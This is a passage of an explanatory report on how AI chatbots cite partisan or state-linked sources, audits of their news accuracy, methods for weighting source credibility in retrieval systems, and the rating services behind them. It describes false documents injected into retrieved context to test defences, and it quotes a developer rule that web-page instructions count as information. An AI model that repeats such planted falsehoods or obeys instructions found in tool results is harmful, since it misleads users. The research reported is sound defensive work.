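Assistants can also cite a source whose owner is hard to recognise. In a September 2026 audit, NewsGuard gave seven chatbots election prompts involving 12 partisan sites that look like local newspapers, six on the left and six on the right. Novaknown reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of these sites, and only one answer described a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

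Two of the sites covered Alaska's Senate race. American Independent Media is behind The Alaska Independent, and One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, is behind The Alaska Navigator. Readers can't tell this from the sites' names. The Juneau Independent, an actual local newspaper, had to point out that it had no connection with The Alaska Independent.

Each chatbot gave only 24 answers. ChatGPT cited a partisan site in 17 of its answers (70.8%) and Grok in seven (29.2%), with the others in between. The overall rate was 48.2%, but it can't be generalized to all election questions because the prompts involved sites that NewsGuard already knew. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The progressive networks published much more often during the period, so this difference doesn't establish that the chatbots have a political preference.

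NewsGuard has a commercial interest in such findings because it sells a browser extension, for $4.95 a month, that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. That interest could influence which prompts and sites its analysts choose and how alarming they make the conclusion sound. It has less influence on whether a link to The Alaska Navigator appears in an answer, which anyone with a saved copy of the answer can check.

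A month later, NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) reported the same problem. When asked which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, for the "Most detailed published affordability plan", and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. That site had published 16 stories, all about McCann. It is one of ten sites that each promote a single Democrat in a competitive race, and NPR couldn't find out who runs them. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, about half of those in the test, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026).

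Even if every story in the Beacon were accurate, the site would still mislead, as a skewed news feed does. A site that covers only one candidate can show that he has a plan, but not that it is more detailed than his rivals' plans. An assistant would have to check the site's other stories to notice that the rivals are missing.

### How often the answers are true

Recent assistants do well on simple questions about the day's news. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from BBC stories in six languages over 14 days in February 2026 and put them to six chatbots, usually within a day of each story's publication. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0%, and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%.

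The chatbots scored higher because each question offered five options. In a one-day comparison in April, their accuracy fell by 16–17% on average when they had to answer without options. The BBC is also easy for search engines to find, so the chatbots would probably do worse with less prominent publishers.

More than 70% of the errors came from failing to find the right page. When a chatbot found it, it nearly always extracted the right answer. This helps explain why every model did worst in Hindi, with an average accuracy of 79% compared with 89–91% in the other languages. For Hindi questions, the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English pages gave different details. An auditor who checked only whether each source was reliable might have accepted Wikipedia and missed this problem.

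Forum AI's results are much less favourable. It found at least one factual error in about 30% of answers. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. Claude had the highest average score for source quality, so good sources didn't prevent false statements. Many of the errors were small, such as a share price that was a few dollars off. Forum AI counted a long answer with one such mistake as wrong, whereas Suzgun and colleagues graded a single fact per question.

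The startup also announced that 90% of answers to election questions were flawed, counting errors, political slant and poor sources. About 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, so most of the flawed answers must have failed only on slant or sources.

Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI judges, which it had adjusted until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. If the remaining 14% disagreement rate also applies to factual errors, it is larger than the 9% error rate reported for ChatGPT, so the low figures are less certain than the large gaps between chatbots. The count of state outlets is more reliable because anyone can check links against a list. Anthropic responded to the audit by asking to see the underlying data.

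### Chatbots compared with search engines

Many audits don't compare assistants with what people would otherwise use. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines in mid-July 2026. The questions were based on 15 false stories, supplied by NewsGuard, that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, such as "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" though Russia had shelled it.

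The chatbots refuted the false story in about three-quarters of their 180 answers. They also had a lower rate of complete failure than ordinary search results. NPR counted a chatbot answer as a complete failure if it never challenged the story, and a search as one if every relevant link on the first page repeated the story uncritically. The chatbots' better result is more convincing because this standard was generous to search. A page with one good link among several false ones passed, even though a reader might click on a false one.

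The AI summaries above search results did worse than both, though they refuted most of the stories. Google's usually succeeded, while Microsoft Bing's usually failed. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on fewer than 15 cases. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers offered useful context and links.

Chatbots and search engines linked to state-controlled or state-aligned sites at similar rates. Such links appeared more often in Claude's failures than in its successes. The sources may have misled Claude, but a data void would produce the same pattern, because when a story is obscure, an assistant finds both worse links and less evidence against the claim.

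NewsGuard's commercial interest is a weaker objection here because NPR reviewed the answers and the results were fairly favourable to the chatbots, although NewsGuard chose the false stories and wrote the fact-checks.

### Why the results differ

Auditors disagree about how to count refusals, and the choice can reverse a trend. NewsGuard (2025) announced in a press release that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, their refusals fell from 31% to zero. If refusals are counted as failures, the failure rate fell from 49% to 35%.

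| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Refuted the false claim | 51% | 65% |

The failure rate fell from 49% to 35% if refusals count as failures, but it almost doubled if only false answers count. Among prompts that the chatbots answered, the share of false answers rose from 26% to 35%. If nothing else changed, 17 percentage points of the former refusals became false claims and 14 became refutations. That change is worthwhile only if a refutation does more good than a false answer does harm. A refusal does little harm to a reader who then looks elsewhere, but it doesn't help a reader who has already heard the story and wants to know whether it is true.

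Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, found that Chinese chatbots failed to refute pro-China false claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Western ones. Most of this gap also came from refusals, as the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. Counting only repeated falsehoods would show a smaller difference.

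The wording of a question can matter more than the choice of chatbot. Suzgun and colleagues changed a detail in some of their questions so that each rested on a false premise. Models that had scored 88–96% on the original questions scored 19–70% on the altered ones, and the most vulnerable model accepted the false premise 64% of the time. In the ISD audit, loaded questions also drew more Russian state-linked sources, but not from every chatbot. ChatGPT's citations of these sources nearly tripled between the neutral and the most extreme prompts, while Grok's hardly changed.

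Vykopal and colleagues found much less difference between sceptical and believing users. The non-credible share of GPT-4o's sources rose from 1.8% for sceptical users to 2.7% for believing ones, with overlapping margins of error, and Perplexity's fell slightly. The claims they tested were well-known falsehoods, so even a believer's prompt could lead to a fact-check, whereas no fact-check would exist for a small mistake about yesterday's news.

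Assistants have more trouble with fast-moving stories than with settled ones. In the BBC and EBU study, journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. The high scores for same-day news in Suzgun and colleagues' test are consistent with this gap, because each of their questions had a fixed answer from one article. A death toll changes from one article to the next, so an assistant can cite a reliable report and still be wrong.

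Switching off web search cut accuracy in the same-day test from 89–97% to 51–61%. Random guessing among the five options would give 20%, so the models could often pick the likeliest one without any report of the event. Real users don't get options, so their loss would probably be greater. But search also appears to have made the chatbots more likely to answer. NewsGuard linked the disappearance of refusals to the adoption of live search, which gives a chatbot something to repeat even when it finds only bad pages.

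These differences in method make it risky to rank the chatbots. Perplexity had the most credible sources in the 100-claim study, but it repeated false claims in response to 47% of NewsGuard's prompts in August 2025, the second-worst result, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). Forum AI found the fewest errors in ChatGPT's answers and the most in Grok's. But *AI answers are a new vector for election disinformation* describes a test of 75 questions about the 2026 Scottish election in which ChatGPT was wrong 46.2% of the time and Grok, the best performer, 9%.

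## Methods for making a system weigh its sources

A developer who wants an assistant to rely less on poor sources can intervene before the search, when the results come back, inside the model as it reads, or after the system has an answer from each source. Instructions and reliability labels in the prompt are the easiest measures to apply, but they did little to stop the models in Yang and colleagues' experiments from repeating false search results. More ambitious methods change the search, the model or the way the system combines answers. Most of these methods need a score or description of each publisher from somewhere else, and errors in that information can carry through to the answer.

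### Choosing where to search

Many search engines let users limit a query to one site. For example, adding "site:uefa.com" to a question about football titles returns only UEFA's pages. For their WebFilter system, described in *Careful Queries, Credible Results*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write source-restricted queries and filter out unreliable content.

*Careful Queries, Credible Results* describes WebFilter, a system trained by reinforcement learning with rewards that depend on both how the model searches and how good the outcome is. The model made 16 attempts at each training question. In one comparison, WebFilter beat DeepResearcher, a rival system, on three of four scores by 0.7 to 2.1 points and lost on the fourth by 2.6. The scores measure whether answers match the reference answers, so they can't be used to separate the gains from choosing better sites from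 the gains from searching better in general.

A restricted query helps only if the model can already identify good sites for the question. It can also hide disagreement. If a model searches only UEFA's site and gets the old page that credits Real Madrid with 14 titles, it will miss the newspaper reports of the fifteenth. Restricting a search also can't fill a data void, as GDI's test of excluding suspect sites from Claude's results suggested.

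### Leaving the page to learn about it

Professional fact-checkers who land on an unfamiliar website quickly open new tabs to look up who runs it and what others say about it. Educators call this lateral reading. Someone who stays on the page can judge only its design, tone and self-description, all of which the owner controls. The supplement seller's medical site, with its photographs of doctors, would do well on such an inspection, but a search for the owner's name might show that the owner also runs a supplement shop.

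In 2019, Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew described how historians, Stanford students and fact-checkers assessed websites. The fact-checkers reached better-founded conclusions in less time. Wineburg and other colleagues later tested six lateral-reading lessons in American high schools. Students who took the lessons improved more at judging online sources than a comparison group did.

*Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (Schlichtkrull, 2024) automates much of this habit. In Schlichtkrull's early trials, a popular chatbot denied a war crime in Syria after relying on Syrian state news. His system writes a short profile of a publisher, with details such as its owner, funding, known biases and failed fact-checks. It runs seven fixed searches about the publisher, and a small model extracts the answer to a set question from each search's results. A larger model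 then adds these answers to the profile one at a time.

The machine-written profiles leave out a lot. Schlichtkrull compared them with profiles by the volunteers at Media Bias/Fact Check, the rating service that Vykopal and colleagues used in their audit. GPT-3.5 recovered 22.7% of the facts in the human profiles from memory and 26.1% with the searches. The automatic comparison was imperfect, and scored the human profiles at only 84.1% when it compared them with themselves. Schlichtkrull also examined ten machine-written profiles by hand and found that they most often omitted the names of people or organisations, such as the editor. They also omitted three failed fact-checks.

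Publisher profiles, even incomplete ones, seemed to help people decide which source to trust. Eleven researchers answered questions using pairs of web pages that disagreed, and sometimes they were also given profiles of the publishers. They rated the difficulty of deciding which page to trust at 1.95 with profiles and 2.88 without, on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult). Some participants looked up the publisher themselves when they had no profile.

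Schlichtkrull then had GPT-4 answer questions from a single page, with and without the publisher's profile. The same researchers preferred the answer that used the profile in 165 of 220 comparisons, and the other answer in 26. They also found the answer with the profile less misleading. When asked which answer gave a better understanding of the topic, they chose the one with the profile 69 times and the other 56 times, with 95 ties. The difference between 69 and 56 could easily be due to chance. The ratings don't measure whether the answers were true.

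Another problem with the method, which lateral reading shares, is that the pages describing a publisher have their own publishers, which may need checking too. Schlichtkrull concedes that background checks can establish trust only for a user who already trusts some sources.

### Dropping a page or describing its publisher

A system that has a profile or rating for each publisher can use it in several ways. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on claims for which Google returned both supporting and opposing pages. One claim was that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over remarks by President Macron. Iran's Mehr News Agency carried the story, while the BBC reported that Pogba had called it "total fake".

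The researchers tried removing pages from publishers with low ratings, and also tried adding a credibility score to each passage's relevance score before choosing which passages the model would read:

ranking score = relevance + β × credibility

Here β sets the weight given to credibility. The third approach did not change which passages were selected, but showed the model the publisher's profile beside each one.

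The table shows results for 287 claims where human annotators confirmed the conflict. The profiles and ratings come from Media Bias/Fact Check. The measure is macro-F1, which weights performance on true and false claims equally. Plain accuracy would be misleading, because a system that called every claim false would be right 82% of the time.

| Use of source information | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2 | Mistral |
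|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 67.8 | 67.9 |
| Remove pages from low-rated publishers | 63.0 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| Add credibility to the ranking | 60.5 | 61.7 | 64.1 |
| Show the profile beside each passage | 66.5 | 68.1 | 69.8 |

Removing pages made almost no difference, and ranking by credibility made all three models worse. Ge and colleagues suggest that a single score loses detail from the written profile, and that the most credible page is often not the most relevant. Filtering also doesn't work on publishers that nobody has rated. Media Bias/Fact Check covered 29 of the 40 sources in Schlichtkrull's tests with human participants, and nine of those profiles were incomplete.

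Showing the profiles worked best, but the gains were only 0.3 to 2.7 points. The wording of the prompt could matter more. Telling Mistral to ignore misleading passages, without giving it any information about sources, raised its score from 67.9 to 71.2, but the same instruction lowered Llama's score from 63.8 to 57.9.

Ge and colleagues also asked four researchers to judge claims themselves. The researchers' accuracy was 49.5% without profiles, 50.3% with human-written profiles, and 48.5% when machine-written profiles were added where human-written ones were missing. They often answered "unsure". The test used only 20 claims, but it is a reason to be cautious about Schlichtkrull's ratings, since a profile may make a choice feel easier without making it more accurate.

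### Training a model to heed labels

If a model ignores the labels in its prompt, a developer can train it to use them. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) introduces Credibility-aware Generation, a method that trains models to distinguish documents labelled high, medium or low in credibility. Schuster and colleagues also used further training, in their case to make a model discount repeated text.

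Pan and colleagues began with existing sets of questions and answers. Software labelled each document or sentence by how closely it matched the question. GPT-3.5 then received the question, the labelled documents and the correct answer, and wrote an explanation that discussed the documents by their labels before reaching the answer. The researchers trained Llama 2 and Mistral models on about 15,000 such examples.

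The training labels reflected only relevance, but the test labels also took account of age and source. The rule was:

label = the lower of (relevance, reduced for age) and (source reliability)

One test used news quizzes in which three-quarters of the articles were fakes written by language models. Another used questions about recent events and included many outdated or irrelevant articles. The table shows the share of questions that the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 answered correctly. In every row, the prompt included the labels.

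| Training | Quizzes with fake news | Recent events |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 21.3% | 48.6% |
| Same questions, without labels or explanations | 38.3% | 58.9% |
| With labels and explanations | 44.2% | 82.6% |

Most of the improvement on recent events came from learning to use the labels. On fake news, ordinary training in answering questions from documents accounted for 17 points of the 23-point gain. Mistral gained more on fake news, rising from 31.5% to 61.3%.

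The fake-news labels were also unusually accurate. The researchers had commissioned the fakes, so they could give them all a low source rating. In ordinary use, labels would contain mistakes, and a model trained to follow them might reject a true report that was wrongly rated low. A single label also hides the reason for the rating. UEFA's old page and a fabricated article could both get "low", although the old page is still good evidence of how many titles Real Madrid had won at the time.

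### Turning down attention

*CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lowers the weights a language model gives to documents with poor credibility scores, without training the model. The model's many attention heads assign these weights, which set how much information it takes from each earlier token. Each head's weights add up to 1.

The method first identifies which attention heads contribute most to errors. The researchers gave the model a question with several good documents and one false one, such as an article claiming that Albert Einstein, rather than Wilhelm Röntgen, won the first Nobel Prize in Physics. They measured the probability of the false answer, then stopped one head from attending to the false document and measured it again. A large drop meant that the head had helped to produce the error. They repeated this for every head on 100 questions and selected the most influential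 ones.

When the model answers a new question, software multiplies the selected heads' weights by a rescaled score for each document:

multiplier = (document's score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)

It then rescales the weights so they add up to 1 again. Suppose three documents have scores of 1, 5.5 and 10, and so multipliers of 0, 0.5 and 1. If a head had given them weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with nothing else in the input, the new weights would be 0, 0.43 and 0.57.

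In the main tests, the model received four Wikipedia passages and one false document. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B gave exactly the right answer to trivia questions when GPT-3.5 supplied the credibility scores.

| Documents and method | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Four Wikipedia passages, no false document | 64.3% |
| False document added, no defence | 36.8% |
| Scores shown in the prompt | 49.5% |
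| Low-scored documents removed | 57.7% |
| Attention reduced | 62.2% |

Across three models and two sets of questions, CrAM beat simple removal by 1.4 to 4.5 points. With perfect scores, CrAM had larger gains over showing the scores in the prompt, but Deng and colleagues didn't compare it with removal in that test. Removal with perfect scores would leave only the four Wikipedia passages. Llama 3 answered 64.3% of the trivia questions correctly with those passages alone, and 64.4% with the false document added and CrAM applied. On the other set of questions, CrAM did better than the four passages alone, probably because some of the false articles mentioned the right answer while denying it.

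The rescaling is a weakness because scores of 8, 9 and 10 produce the same multipliers as scores of 1, 5.5 and 10. The selected heads would therefore ignore a good document merely because the others scored slightly higher. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which companies such as OpenAI don't give customers who use their models over the internet.

### Counting weighted votes

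Another approach is to get a separate answer from each source and combine the answers. A simple majority vote treats all sources as equally reliable. For example, if a newspaper that is right 90% of the time reports that a bank branch is closing, and two websites that are each right 55% of the time report that it isn't, the websites' answer wins by two votes to one.

For a yes-or-no question with even starting odds and independent sources, the best weight for a source that is right with probability p is its log-odds:

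weight = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Adding these weights is the same as multiplying likelihood ratios. The newspaper has a weight of 2.20, and the websites have 0.20 each, or 0.40 together. The newspaper's weight is larger, and the probability that the branch is closing is about 86%. It would take 11 such websites to outweigh the newspaper. A source that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and a source that is usually wrong gets a negative one.

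The result changes if there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose a question has nine possible answers and mistaken sources choose at random among the eight wrong ones. Each source's weight is then ln(8p ÷ (1 − p)), which gives the newspaper 4.28 and the two websites 4.56 together. If the websites agree, their answer now outweighs the newspaper's, because two independent sources are unlikely to make the same mistake.

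Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, built RA-RAG, a system based on weighted voting. It retrieves documents from each source separately and has a language model answer the question from that source alone. If the documents don't support an answer, software changes it to "I don't know". The system then groups answers that mean the same thing and picks the group with the greatest total weight.

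One question was when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* would return. Two sources said November 2018, one said November 2017, and three had no answer. RA-RAG had estimated reliability at 0.26 and 0.32 for the first two sources and 0.89 for the third, so it correctly chose 2017.

Consulting every source takes a lot of computation, so RA-RAG starts with the most reliable ones and stops when it has found four with relevant information. With 1,000 simulated sources, this cut the amount of text the model processed by 99.1%, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

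### Scoring sources without an answer key

Weighted voting needs reliability estimates, but checking each source's past claims by hand takes a lot of work. Truth discovery avoids that work by estimating which claims are true and how reliable the sources are at the same time. Schlichtkrull traces the idea to a 2007 paper by Yin and colleagues. They assumed that a trustworthy site provides many true claims, and that a claim is likely to be true if many trustworthy sites provide it.

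The definition is circular, but a computer can start with a guess and improve it. In RA-RAG, every source begins with the same weight. The system collects the sources' answers to a set of questions and accepts the answer with the most weight for each. It then scores each source by how often it agreed with the accepted answers, leaving out the questions it couldn't answer. These scores determine new weights:

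new weight = number of possible answers × score − 1

The system repeats the vote with the new weights, rescores the sources, and continues until the weights settle or it reaches a set limit.

Suppose five sources answer ten yes-or-no questions. Source A gets all ten right, B gets nine, and C, D and E get five each, with some of their mistakes on different questions. Only A and B are right on question 10, so the first vote, which gives every source equal weight, gets that question wrong. Suppose it gets the other nine right. A then agrees with nine of the accepted answers, B with eight, and C, D and E with six each.

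With two possible answers, the new weights are 0.8 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.2 each for C, D and E. In the next vote on question 10, A and B have a combined weight of 1.4 against 0.6 for the other three, so the right answer wins. Rescoring then gives A ten out of ten, B nine and the others five, which are their true scores, found without anyone looking up the answers.

Google researchers applied the idea to web pages in 2015 under the name Knowledge-Based Trust. Their method scored pages by whether the facts on them appeared correct, rather than by how many other sites linked to them. The researchers also tried to separate a page's own errors from errors made by the software that extracted the facts.

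Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG mostly on artificial sources, which they built by mixing true and false documents so that they knew how reliable each source was. They used 200 questions to estimate reliability and 1,400 to test the system. In one test with nine sources, some were right 90% of the time and the rest only 10%. When more than four sources were unreliable, the performance of plain majority voting fell sharply, while RA-RAG's fell much less.

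They also tried the estimation method on two politicians and a breaking-news account on X. The system looked up each claim in Google News and judged it by what other sources reported.

| Source | Estimated reliability | Reliability according to fact-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 17.5% | 16.5% |
| Politician B | 53.9% | 60.6% |
| Account on X | 66.0% | 73.8% |

The estimates are close, but this was a favourable test. The politicians' claims came from PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, and published fact-checks were probably among the news results. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is harder to apply to specialised topics with few references. PolitiFact also selects claims that seem to need checking, so a score of 16.5% doesn't mean only 16.5% of everything the politician says is true.

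RA-RAG estimates reliability in advance, so it can miss a sudden change. The RA-RAG paper gives the example of someone hacking a reliable account and using it to spread false claims. Until the system updated its scores, it would weigh those claims by the account's old score. It also keeps only one score per source, which hides differences in how reliable a source is on different subjects.

### Copies can take over the vote

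Truth discovery fails badly if sources copy one another. In the example with five sources, suppose D and E now copy all of C's answers, including its mistakes. The three always agree, so they win every vote, and the system gives each of them a perfect score.

| Source | Truly right | Final score if C, D and E answer separately | Final score if D and E copy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 5 |
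| B | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| C, D and E | 5 each | 5 each | 10 each |

More rounds don't change the answers, because the copies now have a weight of 1 each, A has zero and B has a negative weight. The system gives its two best sources the least weight because they disagreed with one poor source that has three votes. A plain majority vote would have given the same ten answers without producing false reliability scores that the system might apply to other questions.

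Schlichtkrull credits a 2009 paper by Dong and colleagues with identifying the problem of counting repeated claims as independent evidence. If a system counts each domain name as a separate source, a network such as Pravda could supply about 150 votes for claims that come from a handful of Russian sources.

To prevent this, the system would have to find the copies and count them once. Frequent agreement isn't enough to identify them, because accurate sources agree too. In the example, A and B agree on nine of ten questions without copying. Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying, especially when there are many possible wrong answers, but the system can't identify the mistakes until it has estimated which answers are correct.

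### Checking the finished answer

A system can also check an answer for conflicting evidence after writing it. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to split the answer into individual claims and compare each claim with every retrieved document. The model labels each document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant to it. The main score is the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts, and a lower score is better.

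Acknowledging the disagreement can lower an answer's score. The sentence "Everyone should get vaccinated" conflicts with a page about people with severe allergies, but a sentence that mentions exceptions for them may not.

Asking models for balance had little effect. When GPT-5.4 Mini wrote reports from conflicting documents, 51.3% of its claims had conflicting evidence. A detailed instruction to hedge and attribute claims lowered this only to 50.2%. The same instruction raised Qwen3-32B's figure from 53.9% to 55.8%. The measure may partly explain these results, since splitting "A reports X, but B reports Y" into two claims can make a balanced sentence look like two one-sided ones.

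It worked better to tell a model which conflicts the check had found. Liu and colleagues tried this on a two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Each model answered from ten Google results, checked its answer for conflicts and then answered again. The table also shows a control in which models were told to use evidence carefully but were not told about any conflicts.

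| Model | Accuracy with search results only | Gain from careful instructions | Gain from reporting conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.85% | 1.9 points | 4.1 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.21% | 0.3 points | 1.0 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.60% | 1.3 points | 2.4 points |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.87% | 1.5 points | 2.3 points |

Reporting the conflicts added 0.8 to 2.2 points beyond the careful instructions. On questions where the check found a conflict, Gemini corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones.

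ConflictScore counts a contradiction from a conspiracy site the same as one from an encyclopedia. One model correctly answered that chewing gum is legal in Singapore and that only importing and selling it are illegal, but it changed its answer after ConflictScore highlighted several official-looking pages that said otherwise. To address this, Liu and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b assess how trustworthy the documents were before answering again. Accuracy rose from 85.03% to 85.19%, or fewer than two more correct answers per thousand questions. This was a preliminary test of one model, which had to judge the sources itself, so better ratings might help more.

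The check is also slow because it compares every claim with every document. Running it on 2,293 test cases with Claude Haiku 4.5 took about six hours, or nearly ten seconds per case.

### Older models and newer ones

Most of these results come from models that developers have since replaced.

| Method | Models in the experiments |
|---|---|
| WebFilter | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Written background checks | GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4 Turbo |
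| Filtering, ranking and profiles in Ge and colleagues' tests | Llama 3.1, Qwen 2, Mistral and GPT-4o |
| Credibility-aware Generation | Llama 2 and Mistral 7B |
| CrAM | Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5 |
| RA-RAG | Llama 2, Llama 3, Phi-3 mini and GPT-4o mini |
| ConflictScore | GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 |

Only the ConflictScore experiments tested models from 2025 and 2026. The models in the other rows date from 2024 or earlier, even where the paper is newer.

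The age of the models matters most for methods that correct a weakness in how a model reads. Pan and colleagues had to train Llama 2 before it made good use of labels. In Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, GPT-6 Sol always sided with the observer who had the better track record, without special training, so a written profile might be enough for it. Qwen3.8-27B ignored the same records completely, so it might still need training or a vote outside the model. The copying problem in truth discovery comes from how the votes are counted, so a newer model could read every page perfectly and still give one source three votes.

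## Who decides which sources are reliable

Filters, weighted votes and publisher profiles all depend on someone's judgement of which publishers are reliable, as do the audits that count how often assistants cite poor sources. In the United States, these judgements have become the subject of a lawsuit concerning NewsGuard, the rating company that also ran several of the chatbot audits.

### How NewsGuard scores a site

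By February 2026, NewsGuard's journalists had rated 38,742 news sources, including 12,765 websites. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* lists nine criteria, and a site gets either all or none of the points for each one.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Doesn't publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
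| Corrects its errors | 12.5 |
| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses its owner and funding | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Identifies who is in charge | 5 |
| Names its writers and gives contact or biographical details | 5 |

At NewsGuard, an analyst drafts an explanation of a site's score and asks the site for comment if it seems likely to fail a criterion. At least one senior editor and the company's two chief executives then review the result. NewsGuard considers a site unreliable if it scores below 60. It doesn't score satire sites or platforms that mainly host users' posts.

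The score measures a publisher's practices, not how often its claims are true. A site that fails only the first two criteria gets 60, which NewsGuard describes as "Credible with Exceptions", though in practice it would probably fail on corrections too and fall to 47.5. An accurate site that hides its owner, editors and writers gets 82.5. If it also published no corrections, it would drop to 70, because NewsGuard expects at least one correction a year after a site's first year. A tiny site that had made no mistakes would also lose those points, though any outlet that publishes much will make some mistakes.

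A model would badly misread NewsGuard's scores if it treated them as probabilities. The score of 15 that NewsGuard gives TASS, the Russian state news agency, doesn't mean that 15% of its reports are true.

NewsGuard says more than 2,000 sites have improved their practices after dealing with its analysts. Some of those changes probably made the journalism better. Others, such as adding the owner's name to a page, help readers judge a site but don't make its stories more accurate.

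### Volunteers, editors and models

Dave Van Zandt founded Media Bias/Fact Check in 2015. Its small team and volunteers place each outlet on a left-to-right scale, grade its factual reporting and rate its credibility as high, medium or low. Researchers use these ratings heavily, partly because they are free to read. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how models that read images respond to news brands, also uses them but describes them as contested and centred on the English-speaking world.

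Editors of the English Wikipedia keep a list of "perennial sources", whose reliability they have repeatedly debated. Its main categories run from "generally reliable" through "no consensus" to "generally unreliable" and "deprecated". Editors should normally avoid citing deprecated sources, which have included the *Daily Mail* since 2017. Each entry links to the debates behind it. An outlet's absence from the list means only that editors haven't debated it enough, much like an F in the intelligence grading scheme. The list can also rate a publisher separately by subject. For example, Fox News has one entry for politics and science and another for the rest of its news.

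A developer can also get scores from a language model instead of human raters. This is cheap and covers outlets that nobody has reviewed, but each score depends on what the model learned about the outlet in training.

### How far the raters agree

In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (2023), Hause Lin and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings, found that they generally correlated highly, and combined them into one score for each of 11,520 websites. Raters whose scores correlate highly put sites in a similar order, but they may still disagree about where to draw the line between reliable and unreliable, and a filter depends on that line.

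Agreement among professionals is weaker evidence if they all read the same fact-checks and share the same idea of good journalism. In *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, Pennycook and Rand (2019) partly tested for this by asking ordinary Americans how much they trusted various news sites, weighting Democrats and Republicans equally. The ratings correlated strongly with those of professional fact-checkers. The public may have absorbed some of its views from the same media, but this result makes it harder to dismiss expert ratings as the taste of one profession or party.

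Language models may agree with each other more than with human experts about which news outlets are credible. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta rate news outlets. They compared the ratings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two raters put outlets in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.79 between models but 0.50 between models and human experts. Larger models more often declined to rate an outlet for lack of information, and smaller ones made more errors.

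The models probably agree with one another so much because they learned from similar text, so their ratings aren't independent.

All nine models had a liberal bias by default. When Yang and Menczer assigned a model a partisan role, its ratings shifted strongly towards that party's side. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) compared ratings from Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 with those from NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, and found that the models' errors varied with the politics of the outlet. A filter built on such ratings would wrongly exclude outlets on one side more often than on the other, even if its overall accuracy looked acceptable.

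Developers have replaced most of these models. In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt used somewhat newer ones, the latest being GPT-OSS 120B from August 2025, to rate 47 outlets. They compared the ratings with surveys of experts and of people from different political camps. Surveying both groups is useful because a model can differ from the experts without siding with any party. *Brand-as-Memory* found that a news brand affects how credible image-reading models consider a claim, so someone could make a false claim more convincing to them by putting a trusted brand on it. The study covered only eight outlets. It treats agreement with Media Bias/Fact Check as agreement with one professional standard, not as proof that a model is right about an outlet. The 0.50 needs the same caution, since some of the disagreements could be the experts' mistakes.

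### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, gives tool outputs no authority by default. If a web page contains an instruction, the model should treat it as information rather than as a command. This rule doesn't cover whether the model should accept the information as true. On disputed topics, the 2025 editions say the model should describe the significant views fairly, particularly those that reliable sources support, but they don't specify who decides which sources are reliable.

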